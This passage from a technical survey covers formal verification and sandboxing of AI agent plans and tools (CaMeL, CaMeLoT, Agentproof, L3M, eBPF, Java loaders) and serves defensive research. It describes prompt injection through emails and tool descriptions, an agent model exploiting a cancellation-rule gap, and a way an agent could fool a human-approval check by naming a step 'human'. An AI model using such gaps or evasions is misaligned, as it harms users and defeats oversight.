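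Soteria can also verify plans that exploit a gap in the rules. In one airline run without enforcement, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation and then cancelled it. The published eligibility formula would allow this if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, because it requires only that a lookup before the cancellation showed business class.

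### Tracking where data came from

An attacker may try to change the plan by prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email, web page or other text that the agent will read. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, defends against this by dividing the work between two models. A privileged model writes the plan in restricted Python, using only the user's request. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values such as a name or an address. Injected text can corrupt these values, but it can't add a step to the plan. The program that runs the plan tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags before each tool call.

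CaMeL checks one call at a time as the plan runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before it runs. It translates the Python plan into a finite-state machine. Each state is labeled with the tools the plan has called and whether their arguments came from a trusted source. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted origin among them. The developers write their policies in CTL, a temporal logic in which $\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every path" and $\mathbf{AF}$ means "eventually, on every path". The model checker nuXmv then tests the machine against the policies.

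In one example, a plan reads the messages in a chat channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a message. The policy is

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send message} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted})$$

Anyone who can post in the channel could have planted a false address, so the recipient isn't trusted. The model checker returns the path to the violation, and CaMeLoT turns it into a repair request for the privileged model. A repaired plan could use an address from the user's request.

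CaMeLoT ignores the conditions in a plan's loops and branches and treats either outcome as possible. This lets it handle loops, which Soteria rejects, but makes it less precise. On the booking agent's plan, it could confirm that a flown check comes before the cancellation, but not that the plan cancels only if the answer is "none". It also treats tools as black boxes and doesn't use contracts.

Nikolaou and colleagues expressed 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for the AgentDojo benchmark. The other six depended at least partly on facts available only during the run, such as who can currently read a file. The researchers compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL on 97 tasks. On 22 of the tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75. CaMeLoT blocked seven plans that CaMeL allowed and accepted nine that CaMeL blocked. If the two ran together, CaMeL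 would still stop those nine during execution. The test included no attacks, and CaMeLoT couldn't repair plans that broke a policy, so the results measure how often the systems agree but don't show how well CaMeLoT protects an agent.

A second test was based on the work of a security analyst, with rules such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated". Nikolaou and colleagues altered seven plans so that each broke a rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This result was expected, since they had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL's checks couldn't express them.

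An injected instruction to stop work could produce an empty plan, which breaks no safety rule. To catch this, CaMeLoT can also derive requirements from the user's request. A language model chooses from fixed forms, such as "this tool must eventually run", and ordinary code turns the choice into a formula. For 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, the model identified exactly the state-changing tools that the task required.

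### Checking the structure of a workflow

Many developers build agents with frameworks that represent a workflow as a graph, so a checker can use that graph without requiring developers to write in a new language. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts the graph automatically from four such frameworks. It looks for structural faults, such as a step with no way out or an exit that the workflow can't reach. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The agent would silently stop after each draft, and a test would find the problem only if it included an ordinary email.

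Agentproof also checks rules about order by combining the graph with a policy automaton, a small machine that changes state as it reads events. An automaton for a simplified flown-check rule would start in the state "unchecked", move to "checked" after a flown check, and move to "violation" if a cancellation came first. The tool searches all reachable pairs of a workflow step and an automaton state. In the faulty cancellation plan, it would find the cancellation step paired with "violation", and the path to that pair would be the counterexample. With $n$ workflow steps and $q$ automaton states, there are at most $nq$ pairs, so the search stays small. Agentproof's structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 steps.

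Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows to test Agentproof and included known defects. Agentproof found structural defects in five workflows and no human approval step in ten, although some of those didn't need one. It also found a violation that ten random runs of the same workflow had missed. These results show what the tool can detect, but they don't measure how common the defects are in real workflows.

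The guarantee assumes that the extracted graph matches what the framework will run, which is harder to ensure when an agent writes the workflow. For LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, Agentproof identifies a human approval step by looking for "human" in its name. An agent could pass the check by putting "human" in the name of a step where a model approves its own work. The harness also must repeat the check after every edit to the graph.

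A workflow can have a sound structure and still fail because a step lacks information it needs. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) checks for this using Lean, a proof assistant. Given a workflow in a structured text format, a language model assigns each step a precondition and a postcondition, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish every precondition. In one workflow for repairing software, each step started with an empty conversation, although the instructions referred to earlier findings. Lean4Agent reported that the final step, which was supposed to verify the repair, had no access to the evidence for it.

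The proof assumes that if a step's precondition holds, the model can produce a result that satisfies its postcondition, but not that it always will, so a workflow that passes can still fail when it runs. The labels could also be wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 of them by hand and found 36 errors, but correcting these didn't change which workflows passed.

Wang and colleagues had a model generate 40 workflows, then compared three that passed with three that failed for each of two benchmarks. Averaged over five models, the passing workflows solved 58.3 percent of 50 hard software problems and the failing ones solved 43.5 percent. On 100 questions about AI papers, the averages were 36.6 and 27.5 percent. With so few workflows in each group, other differences between them may explain part of the gaps.

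A companion method, LeanEvolve, revises a workflow after a failed run. It compares the trace with the conditions on each step, identifies the step where the run probably went wrong, and asks a model to rewrite that part. On the software problems, this raised the average from 58.3 to 65.7 percent. However, LeanEvolve got a second attempt and could use the results of the problem's tests, so an ordinary retry might have produced some of the gain. A fairer comparison used 20 of the questions about papers, all of which the agent had first answered wrongly. LeanEvolve corrected about seven percentage points more of them than a model that revised the workflow without the formal diagnosis.

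### Plans that come with proofs

In all these systems, the harness proves that the plan is safe. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) proposes that the agent supply a formal proof of this instead, much as proof-carrying code does for programs from untrusted sources. Checking a proof is simple even though finding one can be hard, so the airline wouldn't have to trust the model or anything it wrote.

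In Meijer's own, less ambitious examples, the agent writes only a plan, as a structured list of steps, and existing analysis tools do the proving. In one example, a user asks for a summary of their emails, but a malicious tool description contains an instruction to send the summary to an outsider as well. The policy forbids mailbox data from reaching an email with an outside address, and the analysis finds the forbidden path before the plan runs. This approach assumes a known set of tools with correct contracts.

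Meijer reports no experiments and says nobody had formally measured whether writing a plan first makes an agent more or less effective. Soteria's later results suggest that planning first helps. Even without verification, writing a plan raised the success rate on the airline tasks from 34 to 44 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and from 28 to 32 percent for Gemini.

### Plans that the agent assembles as it works

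Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies and concluded that none combined soundness over complete plan traces with scaling to open-ended plans generated at run time. Static methods needed a finite workflow specified in advance, and runtime monitors couldn't reason about steps the agent hadn't yet written. The survey, whose main search ended in May 2026, covered Agentproof but not Soteria, CaMeLoT or Lean4Agent.

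Soteria and CaMeLoT partly fill this gap. Both check plans that a model has written for a specific request, so nobody has to specify the workflow in advance. Soteria also writes and checks new plans as a conversation develops. However, each proof starts with empty logs. If the airline allowed only one refund per conversation, two successive plans that each issued one refund would both pass, and the monitor would have to catch the second refund from the running trace.

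Neither system has been shown to handle open-ended work. Soteria's plans had a median of eight states and can't contain loops, and CaMeLoT's examples are also short. An agent that repairs software often can't tell which file to change until it has read an error message, so its plan has to leave that choice to a model. Soteria allows this if the plan states a condition that the model's answer must meet, and the harness checks that condition during the run. The proof then covers only that condition, so it guarantees less about what the agent will do as the plan leaves more decisions to a model.

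Dantas and colleagues also found no system that could replace a whole section of a plan with a compliant alternative after a violation. Soteria can do this before the run by having the agent repair a rejected plan. If the monitor blocks a call during the run, the model can switch to another branch of the verified plan if one exists. Otherwise, it has to improvise.

### When a tool's contract is wrong

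Soteria's proofs assume that every tool behaves as its contract describes. Suppose the contract for `lookup` promises that the reservation it returns has the number the agent asked for. The agent writes this plan, and the verifier accepts it:

```
resv = lookup(rid)
f = flown(rid)
if f == "none":
    cancel(resv.rid)
```

The proof uses the postcondition `resv.rid == rid` to conclude that the flown check and the cancellation concern the same reservation. But suppose the airline's system gives a reservation a new number when a passenger changes flights, and `lookup` returns the new reservation when the agent asks for the old one. A customer who has already taken the first flight on reservation 456 asks to cancel it under its old number, 123. The agent confirms that nobody has flown on 123 and then cancels 456, so the verified plan breaks the flown-check rule.

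During the run, Soteria's monitor would detect that `lookup` had returned the wrong number and stop the task before the cancellation. If the airline relied on the proof alone, the cancellation would go through.

An error in the contract for `flown` is more dangerous. Under the contract, "none" means the passenger hasn't taken any of the flights. Suppose the tool also returns "none" when it can't reach the departures database. During an outage, the agent looks up a reservation, gets "none" from the flown check, and cancels a ticket that the passenger has partly used. The trace contains a flown check on the right reservation with the required answer, so the formula holds and the monitor reports no violation. The monitor can't test the postcondition either, because the tool's inputs and output don't show whether the passenger flew. To find the error, the airline would have to test the tool during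 a simulated outage or compare its answers with another source, such as boarding records.

A contract can also be true but too weak. In an example from Meijer, a user wants to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the agent's plan deletes every file that matches `*.txt`. The deletion tool's contract guarantees that all matching files will be gone, and the task requires only that those two files be gone, so the plan passes. Meijer addresses this by adding a frame condition to the tool's contract, which guarantees that files outside the pattern stay unchanged. The task needs a similar condition for every file except those two, or the verifier will still accept a plan that deletes too much.

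Editing a tool can make its contract false after the verifier has accepted plans that call it. The harness therefore has to record the exact tool versions each verified plan uses, and check an edited tool against its contract before those plans run again.

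## Admitting new tools and code

A plan checker takes the tools' contracts as given, but an agent can acquire new tools during a task. Suppose the booking agent needs to convert refunds between currencies. It could install a published converter or write its own. The publisher may be careless or hostile, and the agent's own code may reflect instructions hidden in a web page it read. Either way, the harness needs an admission check, a test that the tool must pass before the agent can use it.

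Browsers and operating systems have had to run untrusted code for about thirty years. Their methods can limit what a new tool does to the rest of the system, but they don't show that the tool's output is correct, such as whether a currency converter calculates amounts correctly.

### Java's bytecode verifier

Java programs usually arrive as bytecode, instructions for a virtual machine. In the 1990s, browsers began to download small Java programs called applets and run them inside web pages. A browser receives compiled code, so it can't assume that a trustworthy compiler produced it. *4.10 Verification of class Files* in the Java specification gives this as a reason to verify code on arrival. It adds that even properly compiled code can be out of date, because a class it relies on may have changed since then.

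Leroy, in *Java bytecode verification*, treats the various algorithms for this check as forms of dataflow analysis. The verifier goes through the instructions using types instead of actual values, so 7 and 500 are both just "int". It records a type for each register and each position on the stack. Here is a short method that starts with an integer in register 0 and a reservation in register 1:

```
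0: load the integer in register 0     stack: int
1: if it is zero, go to 4             stack: empty
2: push 500                           stack: int
3: go to 5                            stack: int
4: load the object in register 1      stack: Reservation
5: read the field "fare"              needs a Reservation
```

The program can reach instruction 5 from instruction 3 or instruction 4. The verifier has to find one type that covers both cases, an operation written $\sqcup$:

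$$\text{int} \sqcup \text{Reservation} = \top$$

The symbol $\top$ means "could be anything". The verifier doesn't allow a field read on such a value, so it rejects the method. Without this check, the virtual machine could treat the number 500 as the memory address of a reservation and read whatever is stored there. An attacker could pick other numbers to read other parts of memory.

If instruction 2 had loaded a GroupReservation, which is a kind of Reservation, the combined type would be Reservation and the method would pass. In a loop, the verifier may return to an instruction with a less specific type than before, in which case it rechecks the instructions that follow. A type can become less specific only a limited number of times, so the analysis ends even if the program would run forever.

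The verifier also checks that code stores a value in a register before loading from it, finishes setting up an object before using it, and doesn't access other classes' private fields. According to the lecture notes *Static Program Analysis* (2011), verified code can then run at full speed without repeating these checks. A few other checks have to happen while the program runs. For example, Meijer observes that the verifier doesn't track the range of an array index, so the virtual machine has to test every array access.

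Type safety alone wouldn't protect the airline's customers. A well-typed currency converter can still email a customer's file to a stranger if it has access to the file and the email function. But any restriction on that access depends on type safety, because code that can forge memory addresses can bypass the restriction.

### Proofs that arrive with the code

Newer Java compilers simplify verification by recording the types at the points where execution paths join. The virtual machine then only has to check that the recorded types fit the instructions. A false record would conflict with some instruction and fail this check, so verification doesn't rely on the compiler recording the types correctly.

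George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) proposed a more general version of this idea. The host that will run the code publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends a program with a formal proof that it follows the policy. The host works out from the program's text the formula that the proof has to establish, then checks the proof step by step.

The host has to trust its own checker, the rules of the logic and the code that derives the formula, but not the supplier, the compiler or the network. If someone alters the program in transit, the host derives a new formula from the altered version. The old proof will usually fail, and if it still works, the altered program is safe too.

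An agent could supply a proof with each tool it writes, much as Meijer proposes for plans. A suitable policy for the currency converter might be that it never reads customer files, which is much easier to state and prove than a policy that it always uses the right exchange rate.

### How the Linux eBPF verifier explores a program

eBPF lets users add small programs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. A faulty program in the kernel can crash the machine or give an attacker control of it, so Linux checks each program with a verifier when a user loads it. The verifier follows every path through the program and tracks the possible values of each register. It rejects the program if it can't establish that every memory access is in bounds and that the program always finishes. To limit its work, the verifier stops after examining one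 million instructions across all paths, so it may reject a safe program that has too many paths.

The verifier also rejects some safe programs because it tracks each register separately. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example with an 800-byte buffer. The program first writes up to 800 bytes and learns how many it has used, $u$. It then writes at most $800 - u$ bytes, starting at position $u$. The second write can't go past byte 800, because

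$$u + (800 - u) = 800.$$

The verifier knows that $u$ is between 0 and 800, and that $800 - u$ is too, but it forgets that the two are related. Adding the ranges gives

$$[0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600],$$

so it concludes that the program might write up to byte 1600, and rejects it.

The error appears at the second write, but the verifier lost the relation earlier, when it calculated the range of $800 - u$. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) reports that the final error can be far from the place where the needed proof was lost. An agent that repairs its code from error messages could therefore edit the wrong line. The verifier's recorded ranges can also become inconsistent. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) cites a bug report of production machines that failed to initialize because a register's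 ranges violated the verifier's consistency rules.

### Bugs in the proof checker

Two recent projects use proofs to rescue safe programs that the eBPF verifier rejects. If the verifier can't show that a safety condition $C$ holds on a path with condition $P$, the kernel forms the formula $P \wedge \neg C$, which describes a run that takes the path and breaks the condition. An automatic solver outside the kernel then tries to prove that no such run exists. In the buffer example, the formula requires

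$$0 \leq u \leq 800 \quad\text{and}\quad u + (800 - u) > 800.$$

The second part simplifies to $800 > 800$, which is impossible. The full proof has 33 steps, mostly because it must also handle conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, but it is only 852 bytes long.

The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) makes the kernel pause while loading a program and request a proof, while Proof-Carrying BPF has the compiler prepare the proofs in advance. Cai and colleagues report that the two approaches have let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject. An earlier attempt to use proof-carrying code for eBPF ended after the proofs turned out to be very large, but the newer projects need proofs only where the ordinary verifier fails.

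Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's proof checker while trying to formalize its roughly 5,000 lines of C. For some proof steps, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied without checking it. These made up 7.2 percent of the steps in a set of real certificates, so legitimate proofs had been using them without anyone noticing.

Another bug was in a rule for comparing products. The rule is correct for ordinary integers but not for integers stored in a fixed number of bits. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, $64 \times 2$ wraps around to $-128$, so the rule can prove a false statement. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one false statement is enough to prove every program safe. Cai and colleagues used the bug to forge a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepted for any formula.

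Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is impossible to satisfy. The proof also covers memory errors and running time. Keel agreed with BCF on all 1,588 program files from real projects, rejected the forged certificates and ran 1.3 times as fast. The part of the proof that connects the C code to its specification takes 52,398 lines. Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write the proofs, but the result doesn't depend on trusting either, because Lean checks every step. It still depends on the eBPF verifier constructing the right formula and on the C compiler.

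Even a correct verifier would leave many weaknesses in eBPF. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,766 vulnerabilities. The verifier accounted for 520, and the compiler that turns accepted programs into machine code for 222. Most of the rest, 1,851, were in the runtime, which includes the kernel functions and shared data structures that accepted programs use. The data come mainly from kernel developers' fixes, so they don't measure how often attackers succeeded. The counts suggest that the functions an agent's harness offers to new tools deserve at least as much scrutiny as the tools.

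### Two Java classes with one name

A verifier can also go wrong if it matches a name to the wrong piece of code. In Java, a class loader finds the code for each class. Browsers gave each applet its own loader, so that two applets could each have a class called Account without interfering with each other. A loader could also delegate, which means getting a class from another loader so that they share it. Identifying a class therefore required both its name and the loader that defined it, but early virtual machines sometimes compared only the names.

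*Java is not type-safe* (Saraswat, 1997) showed how to exploit this. Suppose the system has a class R with a private field, and a class RR that returns objects of class R. An attacker writes a different class, also called R, in which the field is public. The attacker's loader delegates RR to the system but loads the false R itself. When the attacker's program gets a real R from RR, the virtual machine checks the program's use of it against the false definition.

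In Saraswat's demonstration, the attacking program read the private field's value, 1, and changed it to 300960. When Saraswat added two more fields to the false class, the program read 6946913 from memory outside the object instead of the field's value. Calling a method that existed only in the false class crashed the virtual machine.

*Dynamic Class Loading in the Java Virtual Machine* (Liang and Bracha, 1998) says this didn't put browser users at immediate risk, because applets weren't allowed to create class loaders. But other programmers could break type safety by accident. They might write a loader that borrowed a service and loaded its own class R for another purpose, without knowing that the service also used a class called R.

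The simplest repair would be to load both versions of R at once and compare them. However, Java normally waits to load a class until it is needed, which saves memory and time, and Liang and Bracha wanted to keep that. Their solution is to record a loading constraint. Write $R^{L}$ for the class that loader $L$ gets when it asks for R. When code from loader $L_1$ calls a method from loader $L_2$ that returns an R, the virtual machine records

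$$R^{L_1} = R^{L_2}.$$

The virtual machine also keeps a table of the classes it has loaded. It checks each new class against the existing constraints before adding it, and each new constraint against the classes already in the table before adding it. These checks preserve the invariant that every class in the table satisfies every constraint. In Saraswat's example, the attack now fails whether the false R or the constraint comes first.

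The virtual machine also calls each loader only once for a given class name and caches the result, so a loader can't later return a different class for that name. To replace a class, a program has to use a new loader, and the virtual machine treats the new version as a different type.

Java 1.2 included this repair, but its bytecode verifier still compared some classes by name alone when checking assignments, so a false class could sometimes get through. Loading constraints are still part of the language's definition, and Oracle's *The Java® Virtual Machine Specification* has a section on them.

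### Tools that change after approval

An agent's harness can make the same mistake if it stores approvals under a tool's name. Suppose a manager at the airline approves a tool called `convert`, and a month later its publisher releases a new version whose description includes an instruction to send a copy of each refund to an outside address. The harness will pass this instruction to the model without a new approval. The old approval would also cover a different tool with the same name from another supplier.

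The harness should instead record the tool's source, name, version and cryptographic hash. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's exact contents, and in practice any edit changes it. The version number isn't enough because a publisher can change the code without changing the number. The hash should cover the description, the argument definitions, the code and any libraries the code loads. If any of them changes, the approval lapses until the changed tool passes the check.

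Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for tool servers. Under the 2025 versions of the protocol, a server that supports change notifications should send one when its list of tools changes. The notification doesn't include the changes, so the harness has to request the list again and compare it with the approved one. It's safer to make this comparison whenever the harness receives tool definitions, because a hostile server can leave out the notification.

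A tool that runs on someone else's server is harder to verify, because the harness can hash the definition it receives but can't inspect the code. The server's operator could change the exchange rates, or start keeping copies of customer data, without changing the definition. The airline therefore has to limit the data it sends to such a tool, check the results where it can, and decide whether to trust the operator.

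An update can also make tools incompatible, much as Java's loaders could have different definitions of R. Suppose `lookup` and `refund` exchange a record called Fare, which gives an amount in dollars. The publisher of `lookup` switches to cents, so a passenger who paid \$300 now has a fare of 30000. Each tool works correctly under its own definition of Fare, but `refund` still reads the amount as dollars and pays out \$30,000.

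The harness could prevent this with a version of a loading constraint. When a plan first passes a Fare from one tool to the other, the harness records that both must use the same definition, identified by its hash. It then rejects any update that gives one of them a different definition. This works only if the definition specifies the unit. If it defines a fare only as a number, the publisher can switch from dollars to cents without changing the hash.

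### Grants and tokens in L3M

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at Amazon for agents that write their own tools. L3M, short for "Lean + Large Language Models", uses Lean for the harness, theorems about it and the tools that agents write. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant.

A person writes the first agent's grant, which specifies the directories, code repository branches, network hosts and other resources the agent may access. An agent can't change its own grant. It can start other agents if its grant allows, but the harness rejects any request to give a new agent more access than its parent has.

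When an agent starts, the harness turns its grant into capability tokens. A capability token is an unforgeable value that a program must hold to perform a given kind of action within a given scope. The network token, for instance, contains the list of hosts that the agent may contact. The function for fetching a web page requires this token as an argument. In simplified form, its type is

```
fetch : NetCap -> HttpRequest -> HttpResponse
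```

where `NetCap` is the type of network tokens. Code that has no `NetCap` can't call the function, because the call would be incomplete and Lean would reject it. Code that does have one can fetch pages only from the hosts listed in it. If the grant includes no network access, the harness creates no network token and doesn't offer the model a web tool at all.

The design assumes that an attacker can make the model request anything. A malicious web page may convince the model that it has permission to contact a new host, but text can't produce a token for that host. The agent can still do harm within its grant. If the airline allows one agent to read customer files and contact any website, L3M won't stop a hijacked model from sending the files out.

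Tokens would be useless if a program could make its own or avoid the functions that require them. In L3M, only the module that defines a type of token can create tokens of that type, and only a short list of modules can use the operating system directly. A linter enforces these rules whenever someone builds the harness. It examines the code after Lean has resolved what every name refers to, so it detects a forbidden function even under a new name.

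### Following one tool through the checks

In L3M, a sealed program is a tool written by an agent. In an example from Eisenach and colleagues, an agent needs to find the TODO comments in a directory. Reading the files one at a time would take a separate model call for each step, so the agent writes a program, `todos.lean`, to do the whole search at once. If the program passes checks on its syntax, type and permitted surface, it becomes available as a tool the next time the agent starts.

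The syntax check allows only a single Lean expression and excludes some features of the language, including local recursion and commands that build proofs automatically. The harness runs this check before elaboration, the stage in which Lean works out what a source file means. Lean can run code from the file during elaboration, so rejecting a malicious file afterwards could be too late. After elaboration, the harness also checks the definitions that the program uses. The program can't use unsafe code, create tokens or assume unproved statements beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

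Next, the program must have the type `ToolProgram`. This type includes a footprint, a list of the kinds of access the program needs. There are eleven kinds, such as reading files and using the network, and the program's body can use only those listed. The TODO finder lists only file reading. If a web page tricked the agent into adding a line that sends the files to an outside site, the program would no longer match its footprint and Lean would reject it.

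The agent could respond by adding network access to the footprint. The program would then pass the type check, but the surface check compares the footprint with the agent's tokens. If the agent has no network token, the harness doesn't offer the tool to the model. If it has a token for one documentation site, the tool can contact only that site. A person can therefore see what kinds of access a program requests without reading its code, but has to check the token to see which hosts or directories are involved.

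When the program runs, it receives the agent's tokens but not its grant. It cannot call a language model directly or open a shell, the command line through which a program can run almost anything. It can start other agents if its author could, and the same limits apply to them. None of the checks tests whether the program is useful, so a TODO finder that always reports zero comments would pass.

For the booking agent, these checks would close one gap that earlier methods left open. A helper tool that cancels reservations by contacting the airline's server directly would need a network token for that server. If the airline doesn't issue one, the helper can cancel only through functions the airline provides. But if the agent holds a token, any helper it writes can use it too, and can skip the flown check. Tokens limit what a tool can reach but don't control the order in which it acts, so the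 airline still needs the interpreter or a plan checker to enforce the flown-check rule.

### What L3M proves and what it argues

Some of L3M's guarantees are Lean-checked theorems about code in the working harness. Each theorem covers one check and leaves something for other parts of the system to ensure.

| What the theorem establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A file tool can't name a path that climbs out of the agent's directories | Links inside those directories that point elsewhere, which the harness checks when the tool runs |
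| A new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's | Changes that a person makes to the grant later |
| The harness creates a token only if the grant includes that access | Whether other code can forge a token, which the linter is supposed to prevent |
| The syntax of an admitted program contains no forbidden construct | The rest of the process of loading the program |
| An admitted program directly names only permitted definitions | Whether Lean's elaboration and the permitted functions behave correctly |
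| A group of agents can't spend more model calls than their parent had | Later loans and returns, since the theorem covers one round of lending |

Eisenach and colleagues argue from the individual checks that a malicious program can't escape, but they don't have a theorem for this. An admitted program can affect the outside world only through the functions it receives, those functions require tokens, and the tokens reflect the agent's grant. The argument is sensible, and they support it with tests, but it also relies on Lean's compiler, the Linux kernel, six small files of C code and the functions that carry out the program's requests. A bug in any of these could let a program escape even if every theorem is true.

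The weakest point is probably when Lean loads a new source file. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that nothing proves a malicious file can't affect the computer during this step. That should worry an airline, because BCF's checker looked reasonable until an attempt to prove it correct exposed bugs. The airline could reduce the risk by processing new programs in a separate environment with no access to customer data.

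### How much work L3M's agents completed

Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a computing environment and an instruction, then runs tests on what the agent leaves behind. Every agent used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task, with a 75-minute limit. The score, pass@3, is the percentage of tasks an agent solved at least once. Claude Code, with its permission checks turned off, served as a comparison.

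| Configuration | Pass@3 | Tokens per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 59.5% | 4.43 million |
| L3M with a shell | 41.7% | 7.70 million |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 7.74 million |
| L3M without a shell or agent-written programs | 24.3% | 6.17 million |

The gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell doesn't measure how much tokens and grants hurt performance. Anthropic has tuned Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions, while L3M was a first version that nobody had tuned for any benchmark. Claude Code's shell could also use the network, unlike L3M's standard shell. The tasks may have favored Claude Code too, because they were limited to ones it had finished in a median of an hour or less in public runs.

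Comparing L3M with and without a shell is fairer, since the rest of the harness was the same. Without a shell, the model had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or whose reach was limited by a token. Eisenach and colleagues conclude from the pass@3 scores that these tools can do about two thirds of what the shell can. Successful attempts fell further, to about half (from 34 to 18). One task may be missing from the 41.7 percent result, since no whole number of tasks out of 37 gives that score but 15 out of 36 does.

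The benefit of agent-written programs is even less certain. The scores of 27.0 and 24.3 percent differ by only one task, ten versus nine. Five of the 18 successful attempts without a shell used such programs, but the agent might have solved some of those tasks anyway. The programs might also have helped more if the instructions had been tuned to encourage the model to write them. They could be more useful in a job like the airline's, where an agent can write a tool once and use it for thousands of similar requests.

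## Changing a workflow while it is running

An agent often changes its plan after some steps have run. By then it may have cancelled a reservation or sent an email, and the new plan has to continue from there. Even if the harness has checked both plans, the run can still go wrong, because it follows neither plan from start to finish.

Developers of office software ran into this problem in the 1990s. Their workflow systems passed each case, such as a customer's order, from one step to the next, and companies wanted to change the steps while thousands of cases were in progress.

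### The dynamic change bug

*Dynamic Change Within Workflow Systems* (Ellis, Keddara and Rozenberg, 1995) gives the original example. An electronics company sends each approved order to its shipping and billing departments at the same time. It then changes the procedure so that billing comes before shipping. At the time of the change, some orders have been through shipping but not billing. The new procedure sends orders to the archive after shipping, so these customers never get a bill, even though either procedure alone would have billed them.

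The company could stop taking orders until all the current ones are finished, but Ellis and colleagues point out that this might take years. It could also abort the orders in progress, or keep both procedures running. Keeping both works for short cases, but van der Aalst's *Exterminating the Dynamic Change Bug* gives the example of a mortgage, which lasts 20 to 30 years. A bank that changed its process every month would end up with hundreds of versions. The paper also uses Petri nets to give a clearer version of the shipping problem.

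A Petri net represents a workflow as places and transitions. Transitions are the steps, and tokens in the places show how far a case has got. A step can run when each of its input places holds a token. When it runs, it removes those tokens and puts one in each of its output places. In the old shipment workflow, preparing the shipment produces two tokens, one for the goods and one for the bill. The company can then send the goods and the bill in either order, and records the shipment after sending both. In the new workflow, a single token passes through the same four steps in a fixed order: prepare, send goods, send bill, record.

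Suppose the company has sent the bill but not the goods. The new workflow has no such state. If the company puts the token before "send goods", the customer gets a second bill. If it puts the token after "send bill", the customer never gets the goods. If it puts the token between those two steps, the customer gets a second bill and never gets the goods.

Switching from the sequential workflow to the parallel one is safe because every state of the sequential workflow has a matching state in the parallel one. So checking the two workflows alone can't show whether a switch is safe, since that also depends on the direction of the switch and how far each case has progressed.

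### Deciding which cases can move

One test is to look for a matching state. Van der Aalst calls a transfer valid if every place that holds a token still exists in the new net, and if a new case could reach the same arrangement of tokens. Writing $M$ for that arrangement and $i$ for the start of the new net, the second condition is

$$i \xrightarrow{*} M$$

where the starred arrow means "can lead, in some number of steps, to". If both workflows work properly on their own, a case that passes this test can always finish.

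However, the test uses only the tokens' current positions, not how they got there. Suppose the airline's old cancellation plan did not check whether the passenger had flown, and the new one checks before cancelling. A case that is waiting for a refund after cancellation has its token in a place that exists in both plans, so the transfer is valid even though nobody did the check. The test also ignores data, so a transfer can be valid even if a step in the new plan needs a value that no earlier step produced.

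Searching for matching states can be slow, since a process may have millions of them. Van der Aalst's practical method finds the part of the workflow that the change affects and holds back any case inside it. Simply listing the differences between the two nets can miss some of this region. Suppose the old plan contacts a customer by email or by phone, while the new one does both and waits for both to finish. The arrows around the email step are the same in both plans, so a case that is about to send the email appears to be outside the change. If it moves to the new plan, it will send the email and then wait forever for a phone call that nobody has started. The algorithm therefore extends the region along paths that split or join, and van der Aalst proves that every case outside the extended region can move safely.

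The drawback is that many harmless moves have to wait. In the shipment example, the region covers everything between preparing the shipment and recording it. The region is the same in both directions, so it also delays cases when the workflow changes from sequential to parallel, even though every case could have moved right away.

A third approach is to replay the case's history. Reichert, Rinderle and Dadam, in *A Formal Framework For Workflow Type And Instance Changes Under Correctness Constraints*, call a case compliant if the new workflow could have produced the same history. In their example, hospital staff inform a patient, prepare the patient and then carry out an examination. The hospital adds an allergy test before the preparation and, after the preparation, a drug that depends on the test result. A patient whom staff have informed but not begun to prepare can move to the new procedure.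 Replaying the history puts this patient at the allergy test, and the system withdraws the preparation task from the staff's lists. A patient whose preparation has begun can't move, because the new procedure doesn't allow preparation before the test. If the system moved this patient anyway, staff might give the drug without any allergy data.

The table compares the three tests when the shipment workflow changes from parallel to sequential.

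| What has happened so far | Matching state | Change region | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Move | Move | Move |
| Shipment prepared | Move | Wait | Move |
| Goods sent, bill not sent | Move | Wait | Move |
| Bill sent, goods not sent | Don't move | Wait | Don't move |
| Goods sent, then bill | Move | Wait | Move |
| Bill sent, then goods | Move | Wait | Don't move |

In the last row, only the recording is left to do, so the move would do no harm. Replay still rejects it because the new workflow never sends the bill first.

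Replay is also too strict about loops. In an example from Rinderle, Reichert and Dadam's *Supporting Workflow Schema Evolution By Efficient Compliance Checks*, an advertising team repeats a cycle of meeting the customer, identifying requirements, developing a blueprint and presenting it. The company adds two steps to the cycle while one case is in its second round. A full replay fails because the first round didn't include the new steps, even though the team could follow the new procedure from now on. Rinderle and colleagues therefore replay only the latest round of each loop. They also require that every step already started would have read the same data under the new workflow. Otherwise a case could pass even though its blueprint was based on a document that the new workflow no longer uses for that step.

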